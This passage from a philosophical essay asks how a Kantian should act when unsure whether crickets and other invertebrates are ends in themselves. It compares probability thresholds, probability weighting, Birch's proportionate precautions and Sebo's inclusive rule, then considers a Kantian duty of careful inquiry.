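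His other objection is harder to avoid. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by bombing a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent civilians. With a threshold of 10%, the individualist has to prefer the bombing. With a threshold of 5%, the individualist would forbid us to kill one snail that has a 5.1% chance of being an end in itself, but might let us kill a billion crickets if the chance for crickets is 4.9%.

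Tarsney replies that we should judge each choice separately and ignore the combined risk. Even if you could kill both skiers with one bullet, he thinks, you would be making two choices. He admits that if you can *only* shoot both or neither, you face a single choice, and its risk is above the threshold, so you may not shoot. Similarly, the company may not use crickets and snails if they are sold only as a ready-made mixture, but if they are sold separately, it may buy both and mix them. Tarsney calls this "extremely counterintuitive", but thinks it is the least bad result available to an absolutist.

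Tarsney also tries to say where a threshold could come from. Suppose I can eat cricket bread, which I prefer, or wheat bread. He would rank the possible outcomes as follows:

1. Crickets are ends in themselves and I eat wheat, so I fulfil a duty.
2. Crickets are things and I eat them.
3. Crickets are things and I eat wheat.
4. Crickets are ends in themselves and I eat them.

One option "stochastically dominates" another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of this ranking, and more likely to reach some level. Let *p* be the chance that crickets are ends in themselves. Wheat gives me an outcome in the top two places with probability *p*, and cricket bread does so with probability 1 − *p*. Wheat does better at the other levels, so it dominates exactly when *p* is at least one half. Above that point, any reason for eating crickets is matched by a reason at least as strong for eating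 wheat.

The argument is elegant, but a threshold of one half is very lax. As Tarsney notes, nobody thinks a judge may stop worrying about punishing the innocent when the chance of innocence falls to 49%. He regards the threshold as a minimum restriction, which deontologists may tighten on other grounds. The argument also depends on ranking a fulfilled duty as the best outcome. If sparing a cricket that has dignity is merely not wrong, and no better than eating wheat when crickets are things, then eating wheat dominates eating crickets only if it is certain that crickets have dignity.

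### Weighting by probability

Huemer's own solution is to give up infinitely weighty reasons. If certainly wronging someone counts against an act with weight *W*, a chance *p* of wronging him counts with weight *p* × *W*. The two skiers are no longer a problem, because a second risk adds to the weight against the act. But *W* has to be finite, and anything with a finite weight has a price in Kant's sense. If *W* were infinite, 4% of it would be infinite too, and we would again have to forbid every risk.

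The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a cleverer version that caps benefits instead. Suppose that no benefit, however many lives are saved, counts for more than 100, and that killing an innocent person counts for −1,000. An absolutist who accepts these values may never knowingly kill an innocent person, whatever good would come of it, but may run a risk of up to 10% of doing so if the benefit is large enough.

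This works much less well for crickets. If a cricket with dignity counts as much as a person with dignity, killing one cricket when there is a 4% chance that it has dignity counts for −40. Killing three counts for −120, which no benefit could make up for. Killing a million could be justified only if the chance that crickets have dignity were below one in ten million. The capped version therefore lets the number of crickets outweigh everything else, whereas a threshold gives the same answer however many the company kills. We could avoid this by giving each cricket less weight than a person, but then we would be ranking ends in themselves, which Kant's idea of dignity does not allow.

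### Birch's proportionate precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Birch classifies beings by the evidence for their sentience, without assigning probabilities. He calls a being a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for us to identify risks to the being's welfare and design precautions. If the evidence falls short but further research could change that, and our activities affect the being, he calls the being an "investigation priority".

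He argues that we must not cause sentient beings gratuitous suffering, and that failing to consider precautions is reckless or negligent when a decision might make a sentience candidate suffer. The precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and he would have democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels, decide what is proportionate. They would ask whether a proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with how we treat similar cases.

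Birch counts adult insects and true crabs as sentience candidates, and insect larvae as investigation priorities. He proposes that companies farming crickets or mealworms, which are beetle larvae, should need a licence. To get one, they would have to sign up to a code of good practice on welfare and, where necessary, pay for research towards such a code. He also thinks it would be proportionate to ban boiling crabs alive without stunning them first. He offers these proposals for public debate, not as final verdicts.

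A Kantian can accept most of this. Even Kant, who was sure that crabs are things, wanted slaughter to be quick and painless. Weighing the cost of stunning a crab against the risk that it suffers doesn't put a price on the crab's dignity, just as comparing the costs of two fire escapes doesn't put a price on the tenants.

But Birch's precautions mainly address suffering, and a Kantian is also concerned about use. If crickets are ends in themselves, a licensed farm that kills them painlessly may still be using them merely as means. Birch leaves room for this worry, since his principles excuse suffering only in the course of a "defensible activity". The Kantian still needs to know whether it is defensible to farm a being that may be an end in itself, and a citizens' panel could only give him its opinion.

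### Sebo's one chance in a thousand

In *The Edge of the Moral Circle* (2024), an essay comparing his book *The Moral Circle* with Birch's, Sebo argues that if a being has at least a one in a thousand chance of mattering, we should give it at least some consideration when our decisions affect it. He thinks that all vertebrates and many invertebrates meet this threshold. His earlier chapter *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022) puts the number of beings we should consider in the quintillions.

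Unlike Birch, Sebo takes into account uncertainty about ethics as well as science. Birch asks whether a cricket might be sentient, while Sebo also asks whether something other than sentience, such as agency, might be enough for moral standing. His approach should suit a Kantian who is unsure whether Kant or Korsgaard has the right test. Sebo also leaves open whether beings with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having moral standing deserve any consideration, so he isn't committed to saying that we may ignore each of several tiny risks separately.

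The difficulty for a Kantian is how to interpret "some consideration". Sebo's slogan is that if you might matter, we should assume you do. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that Sebo is neutral between taking this literally and weighting each being's interests by the probability that it matters. If a Kantian takes it literally, he must treat everything with a one in a thousand chance of mattering as an end in itself, and the company may not farm crickets at all. If he reduces the weight in proportion to the chance, he is again assigning beings a price. He can use Sebo's rule to decide which beings to think about, but he needs another rule to decide what he may do to them.

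The table applies these approaches to the crickets, at a 4% chance, for two different purposes.

| Approach | Farming crickets for flour | Killing crickets to develop a life-saving drug |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid every risk | No | No |
| Ignore chances below 5% | Yes, without precautions | Yes, without precautions |
| Threshold of 5% | Yes, if it does enough good | Yes |
| Weight by probability, with capped benefits | No | Not if it takes more than two crickets |
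| Birch | Yes, under licence | Probably, with proportionate precautions |
| Sebo | Only after giving the crickets some consideration | Only after giving the crickets some consideration |

### The costs of error

Birch opens his book with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed brain inflammation and was unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious, and nobody explained to her what they were doing when they suctioned her airway. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening the suctioning had been and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain.

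Birch, in a passage quoted by Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, concludes that "the risks of over-attributing and under-attributing sentience are not equal." When we wrongly deny that a being is sentient, we tend to do it terrible harm. Wrongly treating a being as sentient may lead us to waste time and money and neglect others, but that harm is usually smaller and easier to control.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong aren't convinced that this holds in general. They note that there are about 10¹⁹ insects. If moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of ours, insects together would matter as much as 10¹³ people, over a thousand times the human population. If we accepted this and were wrong, we might sacrifice human beings for creatures that feel nothing. They also stress that people lose liberty when governments restrict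 what they do because of speculative harms. Tomasz Żuradzki's criticism is milder. In a commentary on Birch, he asks for a justification of Birch's priority that takes more account of differences between domains.

A Kantian has less reason to fear that insects' interests will outweigh ours, because he doesn't add up interests and compare the totals. If a runaway trolley is about to hit either his neighbour or an ant colony, he can save his neighbour without using any ants. For him, the main harm in wrongly including insects is that he must give up using them. Workers at a company that uses insects would lose their jobs, and patients might lose a drug. Farms that would have fed insects to chickens might buy fishmeal instead, and there is better evidence that fish can feel than that crickets can.

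Wrongly excluding crickets would be a worse kind of mistake. The company would be killing millions of ends in themselves for flour, and on Kant's view no amount of flour could make up for killing even one. But a legal ban on cricket farming would coerce people, who certainly have dignity, for the sake of insects that probably don't. A Kantian might therefore refuse to eat crickets well before he would want the state to stop others from farming them.

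### Whether Kant can ground a duty of care

So far the Kantian has no good rule for deciding how much risk is too much, but he may be better able to say how carefully we must judge. In the *Religion*, Kant describes conscience as reason passing judgment on itself. Its task is to judge whether we really examined with care which actions are right, not to decide which ones are. On this account, the inquisitor's readiness to kill a man without being sure of his grounds is a deeper fault than his mistake about what God wants.

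The same idea applies to moral standing. A demolition crew must check that a building is empty before blowing it up. If they don't check and someone inside narrowly escapes, they have wronged her even though she is unhurt. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on uncertainty makes a similar point, that recklessly endangering someone may fail to treat her as an end in herself even if no harm results. This also fits agent-focused accounts of mere use, on which a mistake excuses only those who are not to blame for it.

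If the building turns out to be empty, the crew have wronged nobody inside, but they have still acted badly. Likewise, if crickets are in fact things, a careless company doesn't wrong them. Its duty to take care would then be a duty *regarding* crickets that its managers owe to themselves. This resembles Kant's indirect duty view, but his reason for taking care would be that squashing insects might coarsen the managers' feelings. A better reason is that the crickets may have a claim on the managers.

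Kant did not apply this rule to animals because he had no doubt that they were things. By his own standard, he perhaps should have doubted this, since he never argued for it.

The crew can search every room and then be fairly sure, but no amount of research is likely to settle whether a cricket is an end in itself. Kant's rule demands certainty, so a Kantian who thinks careful inquiry is enough has to relax the rule and decide how much doubt is acceptable. That could reasonably depend on the alternatives. A doctor with a dying patient may have no alternative to a drug developed using crickets, but the company could make its flour from wheat.
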